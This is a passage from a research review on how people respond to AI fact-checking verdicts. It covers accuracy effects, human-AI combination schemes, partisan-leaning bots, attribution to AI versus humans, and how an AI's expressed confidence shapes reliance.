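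The figures in the table allow a rough estimate of what the 2023 experiment would show with a system that made fewer mistakes. Suppose ChatGPT had called 18 of the 20 true headlines true and two false, and each kind of label had changed belief by the same amount as before. Belief in true headlines would have risen by 3.1 points, but belief in false ones would still have risen by 3.6, so discernment would have fallen by half a point instead of 4.5. Better accuracy would have removed most of the harm but would not have improved discernment, because people gained so little from ChatGPT's correct labels.

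People's response to the verdicts has changed too. In He and colleagues' experiments, correct verdicts clearly raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. Their bot began each answer with a verdict and cited its sources, and participants had to ask it at least one question about every headline. Any of these differences could have made people pay more attention to the answer. So the 2023 checks' failure to help on average seems specific to that version of ChatGPT and the way the researchers presented its answers.

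An individual wrong verdict still does harm. He and colleagues found that trust moved toward GPT-5.1's verdict even when it was wrong. A more accurate system issues fewer wrong verdicts, but neither study found evidence that people have become good at spotting the ones that remain.

### Collecting the judgments separately

A person who sees an AI's answer has to decide when to trust it, and the evidence so far suggests that people do this poorly. One alternative is to ask the person and the AI separately and combine their answers afterwards. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple way of doing so, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

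1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer.
2. The AI judges the same case.
3. If they agree, their shared answer is final.
4. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, decides.

The result is always the same as a majority vote among two people and the AI, but the second person has to vote only when the first person and the AI disagree.

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten existing datasets in which some judgments came from people working alone and others from people who saw an AI's advice. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, recognising deepfake videos and judging DeVerna and colleagues' 40 headlines. For each case, the researchers tried every pair of unaided people in the tree and calculated how often the final answer was right. They compared this with the accuracy of people who had seen the advice. They used more than 41,000 judgments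 by 1,229 people.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3).

The cases where the first person and the AI disagreed explain this. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person wrong, and in about 13 the person was right and the AI wrong. People who saw the AI's advice adopted it in 34% of these disagreements when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. The second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% and 53% of them, respectively. The table shows how this changes the number of correct answers, compared with leaving the first person's judgment alone.

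| How the disagreement is settled | Mistakes corrected, out of 21 | Right answers lost, out of 13 | Net gain per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first person sees the advice and decides | 7.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| A second person decides without seeing the advice | 14.9 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| The AI's answer always wins | 21 | 13 | 8 |

The first two rows differ by 3.5 points, less than the measured 4.45, because the percentages are averages over very different datasets.

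People who saw the advice were better at rejecting wrong answers than the tree was. They lost more by also rejecting most of the right ones. Berger and colleagues separate these two tendencies with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how people pick out a signal from noise. In the notation of the first section, where r is the share of right verdicts that a person follows in disagreements and w is the share of wrong ones,

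- discrimination ability = z(r) − z(w)
- reluctance = −½ × (z(r) + z(w))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For r = 34% and w = 20%, discrimination is about 0.43 and reluctance about 0.63. A discrimination score of 0 would mean no ability to tell right advice from wrong, so these people had only a limited ability. With the same discrimination but no reluctance, they would have followed about 58% of the right advice and 42% of the wrong advice, and their net gain would have risen from 4.5 to about 7 correct answers per 100 cases.

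The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree needed a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, while the person who received advice always worked alone. Some of the tree's advantage may therefore come from the second person's opinion.

The evidence is weakest for the task closest to this report's subject. On the 40 headlines, the tree's advantage was 3.0 points, with an interval from −4.2 to +9.9, and the tree needed a second person 48% of the time. Berger and colleagues also counted every "unsure" from ChatGPT as a wrong answer, which put its accuracy at 52%. In the tree, this turns "unsure" into a vote for "false" when the headline is true and for "true" when it is false, a rule nobody could apply without already knowing the answer. In practice, an unsure AI would abstain and people would have to decide without it.

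### Does the combination beat the AI alone?

The last two rows of the table are nearly equal, which suggests that the tree did about as well on average as accepting the AI's answer. It did better than the AI in some datasets and worse in others.

A short calculation shows when to expect each result. The tree's answer differs from the AI's only when both people disagree with the AI. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all errors are independent. The two people correctly overrule the AI with probability p² × (1 − q), and wrongly overrule it with probability (1 − p)² × q. The tree beats the AI alone only if

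p² × (1 − q) > (1 − p)² × q

For people who are right 75% of the time, this holds only while the AI's accuracy is below 90%. In the first section's example, where people get 60 out of 100 claims right and the AI gets 90, the tree would get 79 right, which is 19 more than one person but 11 fewer than the AI. The condition becomes harder to meet as AI improves, and it is even harder in practice because errors are not independent. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person agreed with the AI more than half the time, probably because cases that mislead AI also tend to mislead people.

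In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people had to identify fake hotel reviews and were right 51% of the time, against 87% for the AI. Participants who saw the AI's answer and were told how accurate it was did 6 points better than the tree.

People can add more if they judge only the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. Their AI fact-checker correctly classified 87.7% of the sentences as accurate or inaccurate, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote of several people. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that gave the most common answer. They accepted the AI's answer if that share was above 62% and otherwise used the human vote.

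This left 280 sentences for people to decide. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and the human vote on 71.3%. Because these sentences were 15% of the total, the 10.8-point gain raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, to 89.3%. The improvement over the AI alone was statistically significant but small, and it may be slightly exaggerated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold after seeing which values worked best on the same sentences.

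Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found but not its verdict or reasoning. Showing them the AI's label, explanation and confidence led them to rely too much on the AI. As in the results from the tree, people contributed more when they formed their own opinion before learning the AI's. But as the raters gained experience with the task, the evidence stopped improving their accuracy, and some of the other forms of help began to reduce it.

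### What happens when the AI is taken away

All of these methods depend on people who can judge a claim on their own. If relying on AI weakens that ability, the human contribution will shrink over time. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab studied this using captioned news photographs, some real and the rest generated by AI.

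Participants attended three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o that could search the web, and judged them again. Then they judged new items without help. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed all three sessions and passed the attention checks.

The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by an average of 21 percentage points. People who had started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, compared with 34% in Berger and colleagues' data. The researchers had instructed this chatbot to persuade people with evidence, and it could reply to their objections. They had also removed the six of 55 items it got wrong, so we can't tell from the study how often people would have accepted its wrong answers.

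After talking to the chatbot, participants judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items. Accuracy on real items stayed about the same, whereas it would have risen if participants had simply become more willing to call everything real.

It is not clear that the chatbot caused this decline, because the study had no control group that did the same tasks without AI. Participants may have become bored by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. The final block of judgments also had six items instead of four in the second and third sessions, although the analysis left out the two repeated ones. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a group without AI to explain the decline.

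The study's data are also evidence against a lasting loss of skill. If people had become worse at recognising fakes, they should have done worse at the start of the last session, before the chatbot was available. Accuracy at that point was 6.8 points lower than at the start of the first session, but the 95% interval ran from a drop of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. Most of the decline appeared only right after people had used the chatbot, which suggests that they were tired or had got used to relying on it. The study gives better evidence that a month of conversations did not teach people the skill, since their unaided accuracy did not improve at any stage.

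Experiments with control groups have found that AI can reduce unaided performance, though on other tasks. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematics and reading comprehension. People given AI help did better while they had it, but afterwards they did worse and were more likely to give up than people who had worked without it. This makes it more plausible that the chatbot contributed to the decline in the MIT study.

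The effect may depend on how the AI helps. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in high-school mathematics. Students with unrestricted access to AI later scored lower than students who had no AI, but a tutor designed to guide students through the problems largely avoided this harm. Rani and colleagues found a similar pattern in their conversations. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fake items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. This is one of many correlations they tested, so it justifies a controlled experiment but does not yet show that such a chatbot would work.

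## Fact-checking chatbots that lean left or right

Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to the same fact-checks when they saw Grok's name on them, but the name conveyed only the chatbot's reputation. A company can also make a chatbot lean left or right by choosing the sources it searches and the viewpoint it writes from. For the GPT-5.1 experiments mentioned in the previous section, He and colleagues built one fact-checking bot that leaned left and one that leaned right, and had 705 Americans use them on political headlines. This tests directly whether people accept a verdict more readily from a bot that shares their politics.

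### How the bots leaned

The researchers made each bot lean left or right in two ways. They limited its searches to news sites that AllSides, which rates the political bias of news outlets, places on that side. They also instructed it to adopt a persona with the same lean and to convey that side's principles.

The other instructions were identical. Each chatbot had to begin its answer with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", stay under 300 words, cite at least three sources from the permitted list and end with a follow-up question. Where possible, it also had to cite one or two fact-checking sources, such as Snopes.

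The researchers showed participants a short tutorial listing five outlets that each bot would use, but did not tell them that the bots were liberal or conservative. The left bot's list included The Guardian, MSNBC and Mother Jones, and the right bot's included Fox News, Breitbart and Newsmax. Sources in the answers carried a blue badge if they leaned left and a red one if they leaned right.

Half of the 132 recent headlines were true and half were false. Each half was split evenly between headlines that would be good for Democrats and those that would be good for Republicans. The false headlines came from fact-checking sites. Most of the true ones came from Reuters and the Associated Press, and the rest from fact-checks.

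In study 1, 412 people each rated eight headlines on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then asked one bot about four of the headlines and the other bot about the remaining four, in random order, and rated each headline again. In study 2, 293 people chose a bot after seeing the lists of outlets and used it for all eight headlines. A one-point change on the five-point scale is a quarter of its range.

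### How far right and wrong verdicts moved people

The table shows the average change in trust after people had talked to a bot.

| Headline and verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, correctly called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, wrongly called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True, called unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False, correctly called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, wrongly called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
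| False, called unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

A verdict of "unverifiable" usually lowered trust, though not always significantly. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT's "unsure" answers instead raised trust in false headlines. The results may differ because the newer bots had searched the web, so readers could take "unverifiable" to mean that a bot had looked for evidence and found none.

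A mistaken "false" verdict moved people about as far as a correct "true", but a mistaken "true" had only about half the effect of a correct "true" in study 1 and a quarter in study 2. "False" verdicts lowered trust slightly more when they were wrong than when they were right.

This is partly because people trusted true headlines more to begin with, so their trust had further to fall. But starting levels don't explain why a "true" verdict raised trust less for false headlines, which had more room to rise, than for true ones. People seem to have resisted "true" verdicts on false headlines, but not "true" verdicts in general, since correct ones raised trust by about a full point.

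Perhaps the false headlines sounded wrong. The evidence in the answers may also have differed. A bot that confirms a false story has to find support for something that did not happen, and readers may notice that the support is weak. To reject a true story, a bot may only have to report that it found no confirmation, which is harder to fault. Nobody has yet compared the evidence in these two kinds of wrong answer.

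The asymmetry makes mistakes about true news especially costly, because people already doubt true news more than they should. It also means that people's own judgment gave them some protection against the bots, though not much. Suppose a bot never answers "unverifiable" and is right with probability q about true and false headlines alike. If people respond as they did in the table, the gap between their trust in true and false headlines changes by

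- study 1: 1.71 × q − 1.41 × (1 − q)
- study 2: 1.94 × q − 1.29 × (1 − q)

The first number in each line is the sum of the effects of the two kinds of correct verdict, and the second is the sum for the two kinds of mistake. The gap grows by 1.4 points in study 1 and 1.6 in study 2 if the bot is right 90% of the time, and by 0.8 and 1.0 if it is right 70% of the time. The bot does harm only if its accuracy falls below 45% in study 1 or 40% in study 2. That threshold would be 50% if people followed right and wrong verdicts equally, and zero if they ignored every wrong verdict.

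### Weak points in the design

The researchers did not randomize which headlines the bots got wrong. Judging from the published test statistics, the bots called true headlines false roughly 140 times and false headlines true roughly 130 times in study 1, but only about 50 and 80 times in study 2. These mistakes were also not independent. Participants in study 1 checked each true headline about 25 times, and the bots gave highly consistent verdicts on the same headline, so as few as six headlines could account for all 140 mistakes on true headlines.

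The weak response to a mistaken "true" verdict could therefore come from a few false headlines that happened to be hard to believe. In study 2, that response was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the test treated every rating as independent even though each person gave several.

There is better evidence on mistaken "false" verdicts. In *People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*, Horne and Nevo (2025) ran three experiments with 1,313 people, comparing separate groups of participants and deliberately placing warning labels on the wrong headlines. People relied on the labels anyway. Horne and Nevo interpret this as a habit that people learned from human-written labels, which were mostly correct, and now carry over to settings where errors are more common. They tested only warnings, so their experiments can't confirm that people resist a mistaken "true" verdict.

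Another weakness is that the same people rated each headline twice, and no control group did so without a bot. People who have just consulted a fact-checker may feel that the researchers expect a different answer the second time. This pressure would push them toward the bot's verdict whether it was right or wrong, which would exaggerate their deference and make them look less discerning than they are.

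An earlier experiment gives some idea of how large any exaggeration might be. Horne's *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* randomly assigned 2,049 people to see social media posts with warning labels from different sources or with no labels. An AI label lowered trust in false posts by about a third of a step on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.8 of a step when the bots correctly rated a headline false. The conversation probably explains some of the difference, since a label alone offers no evidence and cannot answer questions. But the headlines also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the conversation and how much to the repeated rating.

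Both bots cited the same fact-checking sites where they could. Those sites had supplied all the false headlines, so a bot could sometimes find the very article that the researchers had used as ground truth. This probably raised the bots' accuracy and kept their verdicts similar. The right-leaning bot was slightly less accurate, mainly on true headlines, where it was correct 80% to 86% of the time, compared with 88% to 91% for the left-leaning bot. Participants were therefore mostly reacting to a partisan presentation of the same verdicts. The results don't show how they would treat a bot that regularly excused its own side, which is a more worrying case.

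### When the bot's politics mattered

The political match between reader and bot had little effect. For false headlines, how far the bot's politics seemed to be from the reader's made no significant difference. For true headlines, trust rose more when the bot leaned the reader's way, but the difference was negligible. He and colleagues measured a Cliff's delta of 0.11, on a scale where 0 means neither group tends to score higher and 1 means everyone in one group scores higher than everyone in the other.

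This average conceals a larger effect on true headlines that were uncongenial to the reader, such as good news for Democrats shown to a conservative. The researchers placed readers, bots and headlines on seven-point political scales and measured the distances between them. In study 1, each extra step between the reader and the bot changed the movement in trust by an estimated

0.099 − 0.051 × h

where h is the number of steps between the reader and the headline. For a headline two steps away, the bot's politics made almost no difference. For a headline four steps away, each step of distance from the bot cost about 0.1 points, so a bot four steps from the reader would raise trust by about 0.4 points less than one that matched the reader exactly. That is a large loss when the average gain was 0.93. However, it applies only to strong partisans, and a straight-line formula is least reliable at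 the extremes.

When the researchers compared groups of bots directly on these uncongenial headlines, bots that seemed politically far from the reader differed significantly only from bots in the middle range. Bots that seemed closest to the reader did not differ significantly from either group. A moderate-seeming bot may therefore be as good as a like-minded one at getting people to accept unwelcome news.

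This result is weakened by the fact that participants rated how liberal or conservative each bot seemed only after using it. A conservative who disbelieved some good news for Democrats may have decided afterwards that the bot was left-wing, which would produce the same pattern even if the bot's perceived lean had no effect on belief. Comparing the bots by the lean the researchers gave them avoids this problem, and that comparison gave the negligible difference of 0.11. That figure may be too low, though, because many participants hardly noticed the lean. They rated the opposing bot as further from their own politics than the like-minded one, but the two sets of ratings overlapped a good deal (Cliff's delta 0.29).

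### Verdicts that go against the source's own side

When a left-leaning bot confirms good news for Democrats, a conservative may suspect bias. This can be reasonable, because a biased source's verdict is more informative when it goes against the source's own side. For example, a biased bot might confirm 95% of true stories that favour the left and half of the false ones, but 80% of true stories that favour the right and only 5% of the false ones. A reader who gives each story a 50% chance of being true should raise that to 66% when the bot confirms a story that favours the left, and to 94% when it confirms one that favours the right.

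Two other experiments fit this idea. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) showed 216 Americans true and false political headlines. Some saw the false ones with warnings from a "Blue Fact-Checker", which the researchers openly described as liberal, and others saw the same warnings from a conservative "Red Fact-Checker". On a seven-point accuracy scale, people rated false headlines that suited their politics at 4.24 without a warning. A warning from their own side's fact-checker lowered this to 2.64, and one from the other side's lowered it to 2.81. The difference between the two warnings was not significant.

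Most people already doubted the false headlines that suited the other side, rating them 2.38 without a warning. Only a warning from the other side's fact-checker significantly lowered that rating, to 1.81. This effect came mainly from conservatives. A liberal fact-checker's warning lowered their ratings of false stories that helped liberals, while a conservative fact-checker's warning on the same stories had no significant effect.

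In *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026) showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation followed by an AI verdict that cited sources from the reader's side, the other side or a third party. Sources from the reader's side made the correction more effective only when the false story also favoured that side. For example, a Republican was more likely to stop believing a false story that helped Republicans if the AI cited a conservative source against it.

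The bots' correct "false" verdicts fit this idea less well. If it were generally right, conservatives should have found the left bot especially convincing when it rejected stories that helped Democrats, but the researchers found no such pattern. Readers who barely noticed the lean would have had little reason to treat these verdicts differently.

Lee and colleagues also found that warnings lowered belief most when the false headline suited the reader, probably because those readers believed the headline more to begin with. In their study 2, He and colleagues report a positive coefficient (0.157) for the distance between reader and headline, which means that trust fell less when the false headline didn't suit the reader. They describe the opposite in the text, but this is probably a mistake, because the coefficient agrees with the experiment on Blue and Red Fact-Checkers.

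### Telling people that the AI is biased

A chatbot's politics matter more when somebody points them out. DiGiuseppe and Robison did this in an experiment on economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before talking to ChatGPT, some people read that its training data leaned toward the other party. Others read this and also saw a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party, and read about Altman's donations and public statements.

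Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 after the shorter warning and by 0.86 after the longer one, 28% less than without a warning (95% interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who abandoned the misconception altogether fell from 34.4% to 22.1%. A general caution that AI systems can be biased, without mentioning a party, had no detectable effect.

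The warnings reduced persuasion among both Democrats and Republicans, with no significant difference between them. People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, rather than dismissing the chatbot or losing interest.

This effect is much larger than the effect of political match in the experiments with leaning bots, even though ChatGPT itself had not changed. The most obvious difference is that people read about the bias beforehand, while users of the left and right bots had to infer it from a list of outlets. The tasks also differed. ChatGPT was used to try to change beliefs that people already held, whereas the bots checked headlines that many participants may never have seen, and linked to their sources. Still, the contrast suggests that a chatbot's reputation can matter more than its actual lean, which fits the partisan response to Grok's name. Even with the longer warning,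 72% of the persuasive effect remained, so people still accepted much of what they heard from an AI they had reason to think was on the other side.

### Choosing a like-minded bot

When participants in study 2 could choose a bot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right one. The left bot's list of outlets had wider appeal, as 75.4% of moderates also chose that bot. Compared with moderates, liberals were 13 points more likely to choose the left bot and conservatives were 40 points less likely. By that measure, politics swayed conservatives more, even though a larger share of liberals chose the bot that matched their politics.

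More than a third of the conservatives still chose a bot that advertised The Guardian and MSNBC. They may have thought it would be more accurate, or wanted to see what the other side's sources reported. People who knew they were in a study of fact-checking may also have chosen more carefully than they would on their phones.

Choosing a bot did not clearly make people more credulous. Compared with study 1, trust shifted slightly more after correct verdicts and after a mistaken "false", and less after a mistaken "true". But the researchers recruited the two groups separately, so such small differences could easily have another cause.

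The right bot was less likely to label true headlines correctly, partly because of the sites it could search. Conservatives who chose it were therefore somewhat more likely to see true news labelled "false" or "unverifiable". Even after correct verdicts, conservatives in study 2 trusted true headlines from Reuters and the Associated Press a little less than liberals did, although the two groups had not differed significantly beforehand. He and colleagues suggest that such gaps may arise partly because both bots had to cite sites like Snopes, which conservatives distrust.

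Choosing a like-minded bot might do more harm when the bot is wrong, because people may check its answers less carefully and so accept more of its mistakes. The analysis of political match focused on correct verdicts, so it cannot show whether this happens. Study 2 also included only about 130 mistakes, which would make such an effect hard to detect.

### Who responds more to an AI label?

Other researchers have kept the fact-check the same and varied whether they attributed it to AI or to people, with results that seem to conflict. In two experiments by Shan, Thatcher and Wattal, described in the University of Colorado's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives*, AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Yet in the LSE experiment mentioned earlier, which Hegemann reports in *The effects of different fact-checking interventions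 on engagement with political misinformation*, AI labels worked better on Republicans than fact-checkers' labels did.

The University of Florida's *Don't Believe Everything You Read Online* summarises work by Moon and Kahlor in which naming AI as the source made people's judgements of fact-checks less partisan. Chae and Tewksbury, in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, found that fact-checks helped people tell true from false even when they knew AI was involved.

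| Source | Participants | Outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Colorado | 370 social media users in the US and UK | Belief; willingness to discuss, comment or share | AI checks beat human checks, mainly among progressives |
| Hegemann | 1,450 US Republicans | Liking, sharing or commenting | AI labels beat fact-checkers' labels by 1.3 points |
| University of Florida | Readers of false posts attacking either party | Credibility of the fact-check and its source | AI label reduced partisan bias |
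| Chae and Tewksbury | 3,978 people in three experiments | Discernment | Fact-checks still worked when readers knew of AI's role |
| *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* | 2,049 US users of Facebook or Twitter | Trust; willingness to share | No significant difference by political leaning |

Much of the conflict between these experiments arises because they tested different questions. Hegemann recruited no Democrats, so the results cannot show whether Republicans respond more than Democrats do. They overlap with the Colorado experiments only on whether conservatives respond better to AI than to human fact-checkers. In Colorado, conservatives responded about equally to both. In Hegemann's experiment, Republicans engaged with 57.5% of unlabelled false posts, and AI labels lowered this by 2.3 points, compared with 1.0 for fact-checkers, which was not significant.

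An experiment with 370 people can't reliably detect a difference of 1.3 points. Even with a thousand yes-or-no decisions in each group, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about two points. So the Colorado result ("about the same") and the LSE result ("slightly better") are compatible.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Hegemann counted any reaction, repost or comment as engagement, including comments that dismissed the post. Horne measured trust and willingness to share in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* and found a weak correlation of 0.3 between them. AI labels lowered trust slightly more than fact-checkers' labels did but were no better at discouraging sharing, and neither difference was significant.

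The Florida experiment instead measured credibility. Participants read a false post attacking one of the parties, followed by a correction from either human scientists or AI, and then rated how credible they found what they had read. An AI label can narrow the gap between the parties' ratings without persuading more people. Suppose Democrats rate a human fact-checker 7 out of 10 and Republicans rate it 4, while both rate an AI 5. The gap disappears with the AI, but the average rating is lower.

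In an experiment by Chung and colleagues with 645 Americans, summarised by the Institute for Public Relations, people showed less partisan bias in judging fact-checks when the labels credited AI. The bias remained when the labels credited human experts and AI together. Overall, people still trusted human experts most.

AI labels do not always have this effect. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism from political attacks?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 526 people saw a political influencer attack a news outlet, followed by a fact-check. Attributing the fact-check to AI made it no more effective, even among people who strongly believed that machines are objective. Explaining how the fact-check was done narrowed the partisan gap in how credible people found the fact-checker. Republicans in Chae and Tewksbury's study saw fact-checks as less biased when they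 knew about AI's role, but only in some cases.

The Colorado result for progressives is harder to explain. In Horne's larger sample, political leaning did not significantly change the effect of AI labels, and there were weak signs of a larger effect among conservatives instead. The Colorado sample included British participants, for whom "conservative" and "progressive" may mean something different.

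Its news also came from 2020 and 2022, mostly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people had used a chatbot to check anything. A 2020 experiment by Yaqub and colleagues, which Hegemann cites, found that AI labels made Republicans more willing to share false stories. Republicans may have become more receptive to AI fact-checks since then, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to establish a trend. Republican politicians' complaints about "woke" AI could also reverse any such change. In the winter of 2025–26, Republicans who had read no warning were already more likely than Democrats to tell DiGiuseppe and Robison that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

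Trust in the news media may explain people's responses to AI labels better than party does. Horne asked people how competent, well-meaning and honest they thought news organisations were. Among those with little trust in news organisations, AI labels lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, more than twice the effect of labels from fact-checkers (0.21) or other users (0.20). Among people with more trust, all the labels worked about equally well.

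The AI labels worked about equally well on people who trusted the news media and people who distrusted it, while the other labels lost much of their effect on those who distrusted it. Party may partly be a proxy for this distrust. Hegemann cites a 2019 survey in which 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side. If party is a partial proxy, experiments that compare AI with human fact-checkers will find different party effects depending on how many of their conservative participants distrust the news.

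## How the AI's expressed confidence changes acceptance

How confident an AI sounds can also affect whether people accept its verdict. A chatbot can present the same answer as a guess, a plain fact or a certainty, and someone who knows little about the subject may use the tone to judge whether the answer is right. Wu and colleagues, who devised the belief shift and belief switch measures described in the first section, tested this by changing the tone of an AI's answers but not their content.

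### One answer in three tones

The 304 American participants each judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions. They rated how much they believed or agreed with each one on a slider from 0 to 100, before and after reading the AI's response. The slider did not allow 50, so everyone had to take a side.

The responses came in three tones. If the claim were that Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya, they might read:

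- Hedged: "I'm not sure, but Mount Kilimanjaro might be in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica."
- Neutral: "Mount Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica."
- Emphatic: "Mount Kilimanjaro is undoubtedly in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica."

Each tone came in a short version with one source and one key fact, and a detailed version with at least two sources, two facts and two statistics. Every participant saw all six combinations in both tasks.

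The factual claims came from questions people had typed into search engines, and the AI always answered them correctly. The opinions came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The AI supported the participant's view on these opinions half the time and opposed it the other half.

After reading the AI's responses, participants agreed with it on 80.0% of the facts, up from 63.3%, and on 65.2% of the opinions, up from 50.0%. The AI was right about every fact, so participants rejected a good deal of correct advice, as people did in the datasets Berger and colleagues reanalysed. The table combines both tasks.

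| What the participant did | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's side | 21.0% |
| Already agreed with the AI and became more certain | 28.7% |
| Still disagreed, but less strongly | 9.0% |
| Did not move | 22.1% |
| Moved away from the AI's position | 19.3% |

### The neutral tone was the most persuasive

Neutral answers moved people most, and hedged answers moved them least.

| | Hedged | Neutral | Emphatic |
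|---|---|---|---|
| Average belief shift, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Estimated effect on shift, compared with hedged | | +5.84 | +3.42 |
| Estimated effect on the odds of switching sides, compared with hedged | | 2.1 times higher | not significant |
| Moved away from the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| How much people said the AI influenced them (0–100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

The estimated effects come from regressions that adjust for the task, the strength of the person's initial belief and whether the person thought the AI agreed with them. A neutral tone multiplied the odds of switching by about 2.1 (coefficient 0.76). Detail had a similar effect, adding 3.72 points to the average shift and multiplying the odds of switching by about 2.4 (coefficient 0.87). Because the regressions let the effect of tone depend on detail, these figures strictly describe the effect of tone in short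 answers and of detail in hedged ones. Neither effect differed significantly in other answers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that emphatic language can discourage people from changing sides. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against hedging, because they compared neutral and emphatic answers only with hedged ones, not with each other. The neutral and emphatic coefficients for belief shift differ by 2.4 points, about twice the standard error, so the difference is borderline. The paper's text says 45.1% of people moved away from the AI's answer when it was emphatic, but the published counts imply 17.5%, the same as for neutral answers. Adding "undoubtedly" to a plain statement therefore doesn't make people more likely to accept it, and may make them slightly less likely to.

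### People who misread the AI

Nearly a fifth of responses moved away from the AI's position, but many of these participants were not deliberately rejecting it. On factual claims, the AI answered a related question instead of saying "true" or "false", so participants had to work out whether its answer supported the claim. When asked which side the AI was on, participants were wrong in 9.8% of responses across the two tasks.

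People moved away from the AI's actual position in 75% of the cases where they had misread it, compared with 13% of the cases where they had not. Overall, 19.3% moved away from the AI's actual position, while 12.2% moved away from the position they thought it held. People who were less sure of their initial view misread the AI more often, but the AI's tone and level of detail made no significant difference. Such misreadings are less likely with the bots that He and colleagues built, which opened every answer with a verdict.

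Most of the people who moved away from the AI's verdict did not switch sides, but became a little less sure that the AI was right or a little more sure that it was wrong. Agreement with the AI rose by about 16 percentage points across the two tasks, and 21% of responses switched to its side, so only about 5% can have switched away from it. Some of the smaller shifts may have been imprecision, since even a one-point movement of the slider counted.

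### An AI that was always right

The AI was right about every fact in the fact-checking task, so the experiment measures how much hedging reduces people's acceptance of correct answers, but not how much it protects them from accepting wrong ones.

The study also used facts that people could look up and that were not politically disputed. Tone mattered more when people's initial beliefs were weak, so it may matter less for claims about vaccines or elections, where many people have already made up their minds. The participants were unusually receptive too, as 94.1% reported at least moderate trust in AI. The researchers excluded ten people who scored below 50% on the facts, which may have removed some of those who resisted the AI most.

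### Confident answers in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) estimated how often people would rely on an answer that sounds certain but is wrong. They first gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 about 7,500 multiple-choice exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted the models to include expressions of confidence in their answers. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "It is definitely", 11% of its answers were wrong in English and 15% to 18% were wrong in the other languages.

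The researchers then recruited people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, 45 for each pair of languages. Each person saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in the other language. For each question, they saw the opening words of an AI's response but not the answer, and chose whether to rely on the AI or look the question up later. The researchers calculated what they call the overreliance risk by multiplying the share of people who relied on strongly worded answers by the share of those answers that were wrong.

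| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strongly worded answers | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Overreliance risk, GPT-4o | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.6% | 11.7% |
| Overreliance risk, smaller Llama model | 25.2% | 34.2% | 47.5% | 55.0% |

Developers cannot assume that a hedge has the same effect in every language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese, so the extra hedging was not necessarily safer. Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so they may treat a hedge as weaker evidence of real doubt.

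The overreliance risk covers only strongly worded answers, so it is not the chance that a user accepts a wrong answer. GPT-4o worded 42% of its English answers and 53% of its German ones strongly. Strongly worded wrong answers that users relied on would therefore make up about 3% of all its answers in English and 5% in German. In Japanese, it hedged 59% of its answers, so the figure would be below 5%, and Japanese would no longer stand out.

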